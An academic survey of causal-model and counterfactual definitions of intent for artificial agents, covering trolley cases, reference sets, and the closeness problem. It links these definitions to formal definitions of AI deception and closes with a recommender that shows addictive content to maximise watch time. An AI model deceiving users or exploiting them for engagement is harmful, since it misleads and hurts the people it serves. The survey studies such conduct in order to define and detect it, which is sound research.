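# Defining intent for artificial agents with causal models and counterfactuals

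## Intent, deception and causal models: the background

An agent intends the outcomes it acts in order to bring about. Criminal law uses intent to distinguish murder from accident, and the usual definitions of lying, manipulation and deception also depend on it. Over the past decade, a small group of researchers has tried to define intent for artificial agents using causal models, which are systems of equations describing how some things depend on others. They share a counterfactual idea, which is roughly that an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

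Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) illustrate the idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* with a case of arson. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. Most people would say that Bob intended to get the payout but did not intend to destroy the car, though they might well blame him for both. The two outcomes differ in how Bob would act if each were already settled. He would no longer want to burn down his garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light the fire if a falling tree were going to crush the car anyway. Causation and foresight cannot account for the difference in intent, because the fire caused both outcomes and Bob foresaw both.

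Researchers who study AI systems have often avoided defining intent. Ward and colleagues cite a 2023 definition of lying for language models (systems trained to produce text) that leaves intent out because "intention is not clearly defined for LLMs". They also cite a description of manipulation in which a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and they object that no one has explained what this means. A counterfactual definition would replace the "as if" with something an observer could check, at least if the observer can re-run the system's choices under altered conditions.

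### Which sense of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The causal definitions concern the last of these, the intention *with which* someone acts, as when Bob lights the fire with the intention of collecting the money. Donald Davidson gave an early account of this sense, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). For Davidson, the phrase "with the intention of" redescribes the action by giving the agent's main reason for it, rather than naming a separate mental event. That reason consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The causal definitions have much the same structure, with a utility function in place of the attitude and a causal model in place of the belief.

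Acting intentionally is broader than intending. The encyclopedia entry describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. By the same reasoning, one could hold that Bob destroyed Alice's car intentionally without intending to destroy it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) also distinguishes intended actions from intended outcomes. Under its definition, an agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected to do no better with any other. An epileptic seizure is not intended, because the person had no alternative. Bob did intend to light the fire by this test, but the test does not determine which of the fire's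 results he intended.

A person can intend to do something later without having taken any action yet, such as intending to write a book review before opening the book. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes people as "planning creatures" who often decide in advance what they will do. In his later work, he treats such plans as commitments that people tend not to reconsider and that guide their further reasoning about means. The causal definitions cover a single choice of action, or of a rule for acting, and mostly don't address this kind of planning.

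Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which is a different topic from intent. A belief that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia is about Tallinn, whether or not anyone intends anything.

Many philosophers want a single account of intention for the future, intentional action and the intention with which someone acts. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply has several meanings. The causal definitions do not attempt a unified account, so a philosopher could fairly object that they define something narrower than intention. The objection matters whenever someone applies a conclusion about the narrower notion to intention in general.

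In earlier work on intention in artificial intelligence, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic in 1990 that defines an intention as a goal to which the agent has committed itself. Belief-desire-intention systems, a related family of programs, explicitly store beliefs, desires and adopted plans. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually take intention as primitive and do not easily accommodate statistical learning. Cohen and Levesque did define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, but their logic takes those as given. One can look up the intentions in a belief-desire-intention program because a programmer specified where to store them. Training a neural network produces millions or billions of numerical weights, none of them labelled as an intention, so a definition of intention for such a system cannot rely on those labels.

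### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, equations stating how each variable depends on others, and outside factors that the model does not explain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce the format with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can pull a lever and divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Let A = 1 if the agent pulls the lever and A = 0 if not. Let O₁ = 1 if the five die and O₂ = 1 if the one man dies. There are two equations:

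O₁ = 1 − A  
O₂ = A

An outside factor, which represents whatever happens in the agent's mind, determines the value of A. A *setting* assigns a value to every outside factor; Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it a context. Their models contain no causal loops, so each setting gives every variable exactly one value, which can be found by starting with the variable that depends only on outside factors and working forward. In the setting where the agent does nothing, A = 0, O₁ = 1 and O₂ = 0.

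Probabilities over settings represent uncertainty. Suppose the lever has a one in ten chance of being jammed, and let J = 1 when it is. The equations become O₁ = 1 − A(1 − J) and O₂ = A(1 − J), and pulling the lever saves the five with probability 0.9.

An *intervention* fixes a variable's value, overriding the equation that normally governs it. The change affects downstream variables but not upstream ones. In the simple model, setting O₂ = 1 leaves A unchanged, whereas an observer who merely *learned* that O₂ = 1 could infer that someone had pulled the lever. Counterfactual questions combine learning from evidence with intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure, which is to use the evidence to update the probabilities of the outside factors, apply the intervention, then compute the result. Suppose the agent pulled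 the lever and the five died anyway, which shows that the lever was jammed (J = 1). If we then set A = 0, the five still die, so they would have died had the agent done nothing.

Interventions can also produce combinations that the ordinary equations rule out, such as A = 0 and O₁ = 0, where nobody pulls the lever but the five survive. The definitions of intent rely on such combinations because they compare the agent's options while holding some outcome fixed.

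A variant of the problem shows why the equations matter as well as the outcomes. In the "loop" case, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five, and only the collision with the one man stops the trolley. The equations are then O₂ = A and O₁ = 1 − O₂. The loop model and the original model give identical results for either choice of A, but they differ under an intervention that sets O₂ = 0. If the agent pulls the lever and the man jumps clear, the five live in the original model but die in the loop model. The man's death is a by-product of the rescue in the original case and the means to it in the loop, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop.

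### Actual causes

The obvious test for whether one event caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first, but this test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

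Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a test that handles such cases. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, an event X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome in a given setting if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and the outcome really occur in that setting.
2. There is some other value of X, and some (possibly empty) set of other variables, such that switching X to that value while holding those other variables at their *actual* values makes the outcome fail to occur.
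3. X = x contains no superfluous parts. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the bottle example, let ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. In the actual setting, ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. Changing only ST to 0 makes Billy throw, and the bottle still shatters. But Billy did not in fact throw, so condition 2 permits holding BT at 0. With ST = 0 and BT = 0, the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw counts as an actual cause.

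Bob's fire counts as a cause of both the payout and the ruined car under this test. Actual causation is a relation between events that doesn't depend on what the agent wanted, so distinguishing the two outcomes requires a model that also represents Bob's choice and what he stands to gain from it.

### Adding decisions, utilities and other agents

A *structural causal influence model* adds two kinds of variable to a structural causal model to represent a single agent. The agent supplies the equation for a decision variable by adopting a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A utility variable measures how well things turn out for the agent, whose task is to find the policy with the highest expected utility. Once the agent has a policy, the influence model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the policy and the setting together fix the value of every variable.

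Bob's case can be written as a small model of this kind. D = 1 if he lights the fire, I = 1 if the insurer pays and C = 1 if the car burns, with I = D and C = D. For illustration, suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 30, so that U = 100I − 30D. He then gets 70 from lighting the fire and 0 from leaving the garage alone. If we fix I = 1 whatever Bob does, he gets 100 from leaving the garage alone and still 70 from lighting the fire, so he no longer has a reason to light it. If we fix C = 1 instead, the payoffs stay at 70 and 0, so he still has his reason. This would hold even if Bob were a little malicious and valued the loss of Alice's car at 5. With C fixed at 1, he would get 75 from lighting the fire and 5 from not lighting it, so the damage to the car would be welcome but would not be his reason for lighting the fire.

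Ward and colleagues allow an influence model to represent either the agent's beliefs or the environment as it really is. These can differ. Suppose Bob's insurance lapsed last month and he has forgotten. In reality, I = 0 whatever he does, but he believes that I = D, and this belief explains why he acted with the intention of collecting the money. Modelling the agent's beliefs is the usual choice when the question is what the agent intends, while modelling the real environment is more useful to an observer who has only behaviour to go on.

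*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) adopts a definition from earlier work: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition does not require a mind. Bob is an agent under it because he would not burn down his garage if fires did not bring payouts.

Deception takes at least two parties, and *structural causal games* can represent them because each agent in the game has its own decisions and utilities. Hammond and colleagues illustrate these games with a hiring problem. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability in their calculations, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, observing the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility,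 while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. This game has several, including one in which nobody goes to university and the firm's policy is to hire everyone who doesn't go and reject anyone who does.

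When there are several agents, the effect of an intervention depends on who knows about it. If the worker in that equilibrium is forced to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps to its policy and rejects the worker, who ends up with −1.5 on average. If the firm is told beforehand that every worker will go, it chooses its policy again. A degree now carries no information about temperament, so the firm gets 0.5 on average from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting. It hires the worker, who ends up with 3.5. Hammond and colleagues call the secret kind of intervention post-policy and the announced kind pre-policy. The counterfactual about Bob is pre-policy, because a guaranteed payout can change his choice only if he takes it into account before choosing.

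Other work combines causal models with strategic choice in different ways. For example, *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a causal model into a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables.

### Deception

A dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. Under this definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him, because she did not intend him to have the false belief.

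The traditional definition of deception requires that the deceiver intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false. Thomas Carson's definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her only under Carson's definition. Neither definition requires a lie, or even a statement. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, and a speaker whose listener distrusts him can deceive by telling the truth.

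Philosophers dispute the details. Some also count cases where the deceiver keeps an existing false belief alive, or says nothing and lets one form. Others require the deceiver to work through evidence, which would exclude implanting a belief by brain surgery. A minority, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that deception can be unintentional. Sahbane and colleagues draw on this literature, as do Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. Both use a core definition close to Carson's, in which the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that the deceiver does not hold.

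That core is ambiguous because "intentionally" is ambiguous. Suppose Bob tells the insurer that faulty wiring started the fire, and the insurer believes him and pays. Alice also hears the story and believes it. Bob foresaw this but gains nothing from it. If foreseen effects can count as intentional, as the poisoned water example suggests, Bob has deceived them both. But he deceived only the insurer, and merely misled Alice, if an effect is intentional only when it gave him a reason to act. Sahbane and colleagues take this narrower reading, in which an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that provide sufficient reason for its choice of policy.

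### Having an intention, knowing it and reporting it

In simple cases, an adult who intends something also knows it and can say so, but any of these can be true without the others. A dog that scratches at a door to get out and stops when the door opens meets the counterfactual test for intending to get out, but it cannot tell anyone so. A man may make a cutting remark to humiliate a colleague and sincerely deny that intention to himself and others. Conversely, a language model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I did it for the money" whether or not money influenced what it did.

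Anscombe tied acting intentionally to knowing what one is doing, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of knowledge need not involve conscious belief. The model of the arson has variables for the fire, the payout, the car and Bob's utility, but none for what Bob notices about himself or what he would tell the police. A definition of intent written in the model's variables therefore gives the same result whatever Bob notices or would say.

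## Intent as a reason that disappears when the outcome is guaranteed

The counterfactual test for intent came out of research on how people judge one another. When an action has several effects, observers can readily tell the intended effect from the side effects. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues tried to explain how they do this in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapted the idea to structural causal models and revised it to handle several difficult cases.

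### The 2015 account

The 2015 account uses influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities. To identify an agent's intention, we first find the policy with the highest expected utility. We then find the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, which is the complete assignment of values with the highest product of utility and probability. Finally, we look for a minimal set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. The intention consists of those nodes with their foreseen values.

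In the ordinary trolley problem, saving the five adds 5 to the agent's utility and the death of the one man subtracts 1. If we delete the man's death from the diagram, pulling the lever is still best, so his death is a side effect. If we delete the survival of the five, the agent has no reason to pull the lever, so their survival is intended.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the idea of removing nodes ambiguous, because it is unclear what happens to whatever depends on a missing node. Ashton instead forbids the node from taking its foreseen value. In simple cases, forbidding an outcome gives the same answer as guaranteeing it. Suppose an outcome is worth v to the agent and only the chosen action produces it. Forbidding the outcome makes the action worse by v, and guaranteeing it makes the alternative better by v, so the action's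 advantage shrinks by v either way. This equivalence depends on utilities being additive.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also wanted intentions to cover plans. They invented a track layout with one person on the main track, five on a side track, and nobody on a second side track that branches off the first. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five people, which looks very wrong to anyone who doesn't know that a second switch can divert it onto the empty track. The best policy is to throw both, so the model infers that an agent who throws the first switch intends to throw the second and save everyone.

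The researchers tested the model by asking 100 people recruited online about 11 trolley dilemmas. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of Hank, the man at the switch. The published results cover only the cases in which Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it "in order to kill" those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. The model had to answer without being given Hank's utilities. It started from a low probability that he wanted anyone dead and revised this based on what he did. For instance, if Hank diverts the trolley from one stranger towards five, malice becomes much more probable.

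In every dilemma, participants were more inclined to say Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They attributed an intention to kill most often when the switch saved no lives on balance or sent the trolley toward his brother. The correlation between the model's predictions and participants' answers was 0.97 with five free parameters and 0.95 with three.

That close fit covers a rather narrow set of cases. All 11 dilemmas used two separate tracks, so nobody's death was the means of saving anyone else. For the loop track, where hitting the man does stop the trolley, the researchers compared their model only with published findings about permissibility. The experiment therefore supports the view that people infer reasons from actions, but it is much weaker evidence that the counterfactual test distinguishes means from side effects as people would.

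### The 2018 definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define three things: intending an action, intending to affect some variables, and intending to bring about a particular outcome. (A companion definition covers degrees of blameworthiness.) All three rest on expected utility. Let V(a) be the expected utility of action a:

V(a) = Σ Pr(s) · u(a, s)

Here s ranges over the situations the agent considers possible, Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives each one before acting, and u(a, s) is the utility of the whole world that results from doing a in s. A situation includes both a setting and a set of equations, because the agent may be unsure what state the world is in and how it works.

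An agent that took action a intended to take it if at least one other action was available and V(a) ≥ V(a′) for every available action a′.

An agent can intend an action only if it had an alternative, and this requirement excludes more than seizures. Davidson imagined a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that he had no other option at the moment he let go, so he did not intend to let go, even if he would have done so intentionally at that same moment had he stayed calm. A person acting with a gun to his head is a harder case. He intended what he did if we count refusing, and dying, among his options, but not if we regard him as having no real choice.

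**Intending to affect variables.** For any set of variables O, let V(a′, O ← a) be the expected utility of doing a′ when every variable in O takes the value that a would have given it. Let REF(a) be the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare a. An agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set O′ that contains O and meets two conditions:

1. V(a) ≤ V(a′, O′ ← a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
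2. For every strict subset O* of O′, V(a) > V(a′, O* ← a) for every a′ in REF(a).

The inequality in condition 1 expresses the idea from the arson case. Once the variables in O′ are sure to turn out as they would have under a, some alternative is at least as good as a, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose a. The alternative doesn't have to be better. If lighting the fire had no downside for Bob, a guaranteed payout would have left him indifferent between lighting it and not, and he would still count as having intended to collect the payout. Condition 2 requires O′ to be minimal, which prevents us from adding outcomes that made no difference.

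When an action is risky, guaranteeing its outcome means fixing the outcome to whatever the action would have produced in each situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor whose patient will die of lung cancer without a dangerous operation. Suppose the operation has a 30% chance of success, the patient's life is worth 100, and operating reduces the total value by 1. Operating is then worth 29 and not operating 0. To test whether the doctor intends to affect the patient's survival, we imagine that the patient lives in exactly those situations in which the operation would have worked, rather than in all situations. Not operating is then worth 30, which is more than the 29 for operating, so the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives.

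But suppose the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect survival and did affect it, yet nobody would say that the doctor intended the death. A further definition is therefore needed to specify which value of the variable the agent intended.

An agent **intends to bring about** O = o by doing a if it intends to affect O by doing a, O = o has a positive probability under a, and no other value that O could take under a has a higher expected utility.

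Living and dying are both possible results of the operation and living is better, so the doctor intends the cure. The definition doesn't require the cure to happen. Ashton regards this as a strength, because the law punishes failed attempts. It also lets an agent apply the definition to itself while still deciding what to do.

### Several reasons at once

The larger set O′ is needed for agents who have more than one reason to act. Louis wants his cousin Rufus dead so that he can inherit, and he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will be having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. If he thinks planting the bomb carries a one in ten chance of jail, planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rufus is going to die anyway, doing nothing is worth 100 and Louis stays at home. If Sibella is going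 to die anyway, doing nothing is still worth 0 and he plants the bomb, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. The bomb is still worth 80. If only Rufus is certain to die, doing nothing is worth 50, so Louis goes ahead to kill Sibella. If only Sibella is certain to die, he goes ahead to kill Rufus. Testing one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. But if both deaths are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, so he does not go ahead. Since neither guarantee alone would stop him, the minimal set contains both deaths, and he intends each of them. Ashton raises the same difficulty with an aircraft bomber who holds two insurance policies, and suggests possibly merging outcomes that have the same causes and are both welcome instead.

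The minimality test must cover every smaller set of outcomes, including those that omit the outcome we are asking about. Ashton's restatement of the definition covers only the smaller sets that still contain that outcome, which would make side effects count as intended. If Louis cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing both deaths is enough to keep him at home, but guaranteeing Sibella's alone is not. Under Ashton's wording, the pair would then be minimal when we ask about Sibella, and Louis would intend to affect whether she dies. Under the original wording, the pair is not minimal, because guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough by itself.

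The smaller sets in condition 2 include the empty set. With nothing guaranteed, the condition requires a to be strictly better than everything in the reference set, so an agent who does something it considers worse than an alternative in that set intends no outcome by it. This gives the right answer in an old puzzle from Chisholm. A different Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, becomes agitated, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but as far as he knew, running over the pedestrian was worse than not doing so. He therefore did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Cohen and Levesque needed a special condition in their logic to get this result.

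The definition gives an odd result if the first Louis's chance of jail rises to three in ten and he again values each death at 50. The bomb is then worth 40 to him, but if either death were guaranteed, he would stay at home. He intends to affect whether Rufus dies and intends to affect whether Sibella dies, but he does not intend to affect the pair, because the pair is no longer minimal. Since intending to affect each outcome does not imply intending to affect both together, anyone using the definition would have to ask about outcomes individually as well as together.

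### What the agent might have done instead

Before 2018, Kleiman-Weiner and others compared the chosen action with all the alternatives. The reference set can limit the comparison to some of them, which can change whether an outcome counts as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000. Job 1 would also impress his girlfriend, and job 2 would make his parents happy. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend is worth 3, pleasing his parents is worth 2, and working is worth −1. Job 1 is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, job 2 is worth 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, and having no job is worth 0, so he takes job 1. The table shows what each option is worth to him once we guarantee the results that job 1 would have had.

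| Guaranteed | Job 1 | No job | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Money | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Girlfriend impressed | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If the alternative is having no job, his reason for taking job 1 disappears only when both the money and impressing his girlfriend are guaranteed, so he intends both. If the alternative is job 2, guaranteeing that he impresses his girlfriend is enough to remove his reason, so he doesn't intend to earn the money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that we treat the $1,000 as given if everybody expected him to take job 2.

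Both answers seem right, because they answer different questions. The man works for the money and to impress his girlfriend, and he works at job 1 in particular to impress her. But it seems wrong to put both alternatives in the reference set and expect a complete list of his intentions. With job 2 in the set, guaranteeing that his girlfriend is impressed is enough to make some alternative better than job 1, so minimality excludes the money again.

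The example of Daniel, a philanthropist, shows that this can go badly wrong. He values each school and each clinic at 1, and any programme costs him 1 in overhead. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, so it is worth 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses programme 1, presumably intending to support both schools and clinics. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to programme 2, which would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, he would not switch, because programme 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. So when the reference set contains every alternative, he counts as intending to support schools but not clinics. When it contains only doing nothing, he counts as intending both, because doing nothing would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed, and 9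 with both, and only 9 exceeds the 8 he gets from programme 1.

Doing nothing is not always the right comparison either. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, or save nobody. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of saving anyone subtracts 1. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving Tom and Jim is worth only 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to protect his shoes, which would have survived anyway. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect the shoes too, because if they were sure to stay clean, saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19 and he would do that instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want this result, and they suggest including in the reference set whatever society would regard as the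 moral choice.

They anticipate the complaint that the choice of reference set is ad hoc. They reply that people do usually compare an action with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects, and that large sets of actions require more computation. More generally, they would include the actions that seem appropriate from different points of view, such as the cheapest and the socially best. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, agrees that in most cases we can compare acting with not acting. But an action cannot belong to its own reference set, so if an agent's default is to do nothing, and it does nothing, we need another comparison to determine what it intended.

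The reply justifies having a reference set, but not who should choose it. Adding an alternative to the list can change whether we attribute an unflattering motive to the man with the new shoes, even though nothing about him has changed. A company explaining its own system's behaviour could leave out the one alternative that would have revealed such a motive. It would be safer to test the action against each alternative separately and report all the answers. Daniel then intends to support schools and clinics rather than do nothing, and intends to support schools rather than choose programme 2, which seems to describe his intentions fully. The drawback is that "what did the agent intend?" no longer has a single answer.

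### What counts as a separate outcome

The definitions also depend on the choice of variables, as the loop version of the trolley problem shows most clearly. Let TH = 1 if the trolley hits the man on the side track, D = 1 if he dies and TS = 1 if the trolley stops before reaching the five. The hit causes both the death and the stopping, so D = TH and TS = TH. Suppose the agent's utility falls by 1 for each death and by 0.1 if it pulls the lever. Its utility is then −1.1 if it pulls the lever and −5 if it doesn't.

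If the hit is guaranteed, the man dies and the trolley stops whether or not the agent pulls the lever. Leaving the lever alone is then worth −1, so the agent no longer has a reason to pull it. If only the man's death is guaranteed, leaving the lever alone means that he and the five others die, for a total of −6, so the agent still has a reason to pull it. The agent therefore intended to hit the man but not to kill him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had reached the same verdict in 2015.

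If the model leaves out the variable for the hit, the man's death itself stops the trolley, so TS = D. Guaranteeing the death then saves the five, which makes leaving the lever alone worth −1, and the agent counts as having intended to kill him. The result changes even though the tracks, the trolley and the agent's preferences are the same.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, as causation does. They say that the model without a separate variable for the hit suits an agent who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is reasonable as a description of a person, since it makes the variables part of the agent's own view of the situation. It is less comfortable as a moral result, because an agent could avoid having intended a death merely by drawing finer distinctions.

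Philosophers call this the closeness problem, which *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes as the difficulty of distinguishing closely related parts of an action.

The doctrine of double effect permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as ends or means. Critics object that a bomber who wants to terrorise a population only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends, so even he could deny intending their deaths. The same problem arises in a causal model that uses separate variables for "hit" and "dies".

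*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) treats the dependence on description as part of intention itself. In its logic, what an agent intends depends on how it frames the decision problem, so it can intend something without intending everything that comes with it. Unlike the causal definitions, the logic does not yet include beliefs.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) notes that most philosophers, and people in experiments, accept switching the trolley in some cases where the harm is a means, such as the loop. To account for these cases, Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* the effect will occur. The counterfactual test cannot distinguish these, because an agent who pulls the lever only because the man will be hit loses the reason to pull it once the hit is guaranteed, just as an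 agent who pulls it in order to hit him does.

The test gives a clear answer when a death is plainly a means. Suppose the man on an ordinary side track is about to blow up ten other people. Guaranteeing his death would not save the five, and guaranteeing that the five survive would not save the ten. The agent loses its reason to pull the lever only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends to kill the man and to save the five.

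The choice of variables causes a different kind of problem in an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A student can study for an exam, which has a utility of −1 for her. Studying brings good grades, worth 10 to her, and good grades bring a job, also worth 10. Studying is therefore worth 19 in total, and not studying is worth 0. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. She would then not study, so the definition says she intends to get good grades. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, and she would still study. Guaranteeing both would also stop her from studying, but guaranteeing the grades is enough, so the definition's minimality condition excludes the job. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job, even though she values it as much as the grades and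 it would have been reason enough to study.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and attaching the first 10 to that instead. Guaranteeing only the accomplishment or only the job leaves not studying worth 10. Guaranteeing both makes not studying worth 20, so the pair is minimal and she intends the job. She still intends the grades, because they lead to both the accomplishment and the job.

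The repair works, and the principle behind it is sensible. A variable that is both a means and an end should be split into two variables. Influence diagrams do this automatically because they put utilities in separate nodes, but the modeller still has to notice when the repair is needed. Adding a variable removes the agent's intention to kill in the loop example and gives the student an intention she lacked in the exam example. Neither the model with the extra variable nor the one without it makes a false prediction about what anyone will do, so observing the agent's choices would not show which model to use.

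### Intending and hoping

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition of intending to bring about an outcome fits ordinary usage when an action's results are certain or nearly so. They are less sure about risky actions. By their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win $5,000,000, but it would be more natural to say that the buyer *hopes* to. They say the same of a doctor who operates with a 30% chance of complete remission. People can also hope for less than the best possible result. The buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with ten years of remission.

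Criminal law has reasons to keep the stronger word, "intends", even when success is unlikely. Ashton cites a legal example in which an assassin shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss, but hits his target. He intended to kill, because otherwise people could attempt unlikely killings with impunity. The lottery and the assassin differ less in their odds than in how we talk about them, so a low probability does not seem a good reason to stop using the word.

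The requirement that the outcome be the best possible is harder to defend. A burglar who hopes for diamonds but takes silver presumably meant to take the silver too. Yet if the model represents what he finds as a single variable whose best value is diamonds, the requirement implies that he intended to take only diamonds. Ashton calls the requirement quite extreme in some situations, since an outcome that is good but not the best may be enough. Ward and colleagues add that the agent may be unable to influence the best outcome, such as a viewer falling asleep with a video app running.

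### The information and computation required

Every verdict so far has depended on assigning utilities to combinations of events that the model's equations rule out, such as a trolley hitting a man on a side track when nobody has pulled the lever. Ashton doubts that such utilities always make sense, and asks whether a utility function that covers them contains hidden causal information. They are easy to calculate in the examples above because each outcome has a fixed value and we add those values up. If an agent's utility isn't a sum of this kind, each impossible combination needs its own value, and it isn't obvious what would make that value correct.

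Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes real effort. They also leave open whether maximising expected utility is the right rule, and mention the alternative of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Changing the rule would change what the agent would have done if the outcome were guaranteed, and so could change what it intended.

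Even with all the numbers supplied, it can take a long calculation to check whether an agent intended an outcome. Checking an intended action is quick because it only requires comparing expected utilities, but for an outcome one must find a suitable larger set and then show that no smaller set would do. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause has a similar structure, and that problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems generally thought to be harder than those whose solutions are quick to check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that intent is equally hard.

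They expect practical cases to be easier because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent. Twenty outcome variables can form more than a million sets, but only 1,350 non-empty sets remain if no intention involves more than three variables. Limiting sets to at most k variables makes the work grow as a polynomial of degree k in the size of the model, but the limit must be justified for the agent in question.

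## Intent towards outcomes the agent believes it can cause

Under the 2018 definitions, an agent intends only the best outcome its action could have, whether or not it can help bring that outcome about. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a content recommender, an algorithm that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm knows which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch anything addictive but otherwise watch only what matches their taste. The algorithm can therefore keep every user watching either by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone addictive content. Suppose it shows everyone addictive content.

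Ward and colleagues then add a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm counts as watching. They give no numbers for this, so suppose that 40% of users want comedy, 40% want drama and 20% fall asleep whatever is on. An awake user who likes the video watches for one hour, a sleeping user counts as watching for eight, and the algorithm's utility is the number of hours counted. Addictive content then has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.4, compared with 0.4 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.0 for showing everyone comedy.

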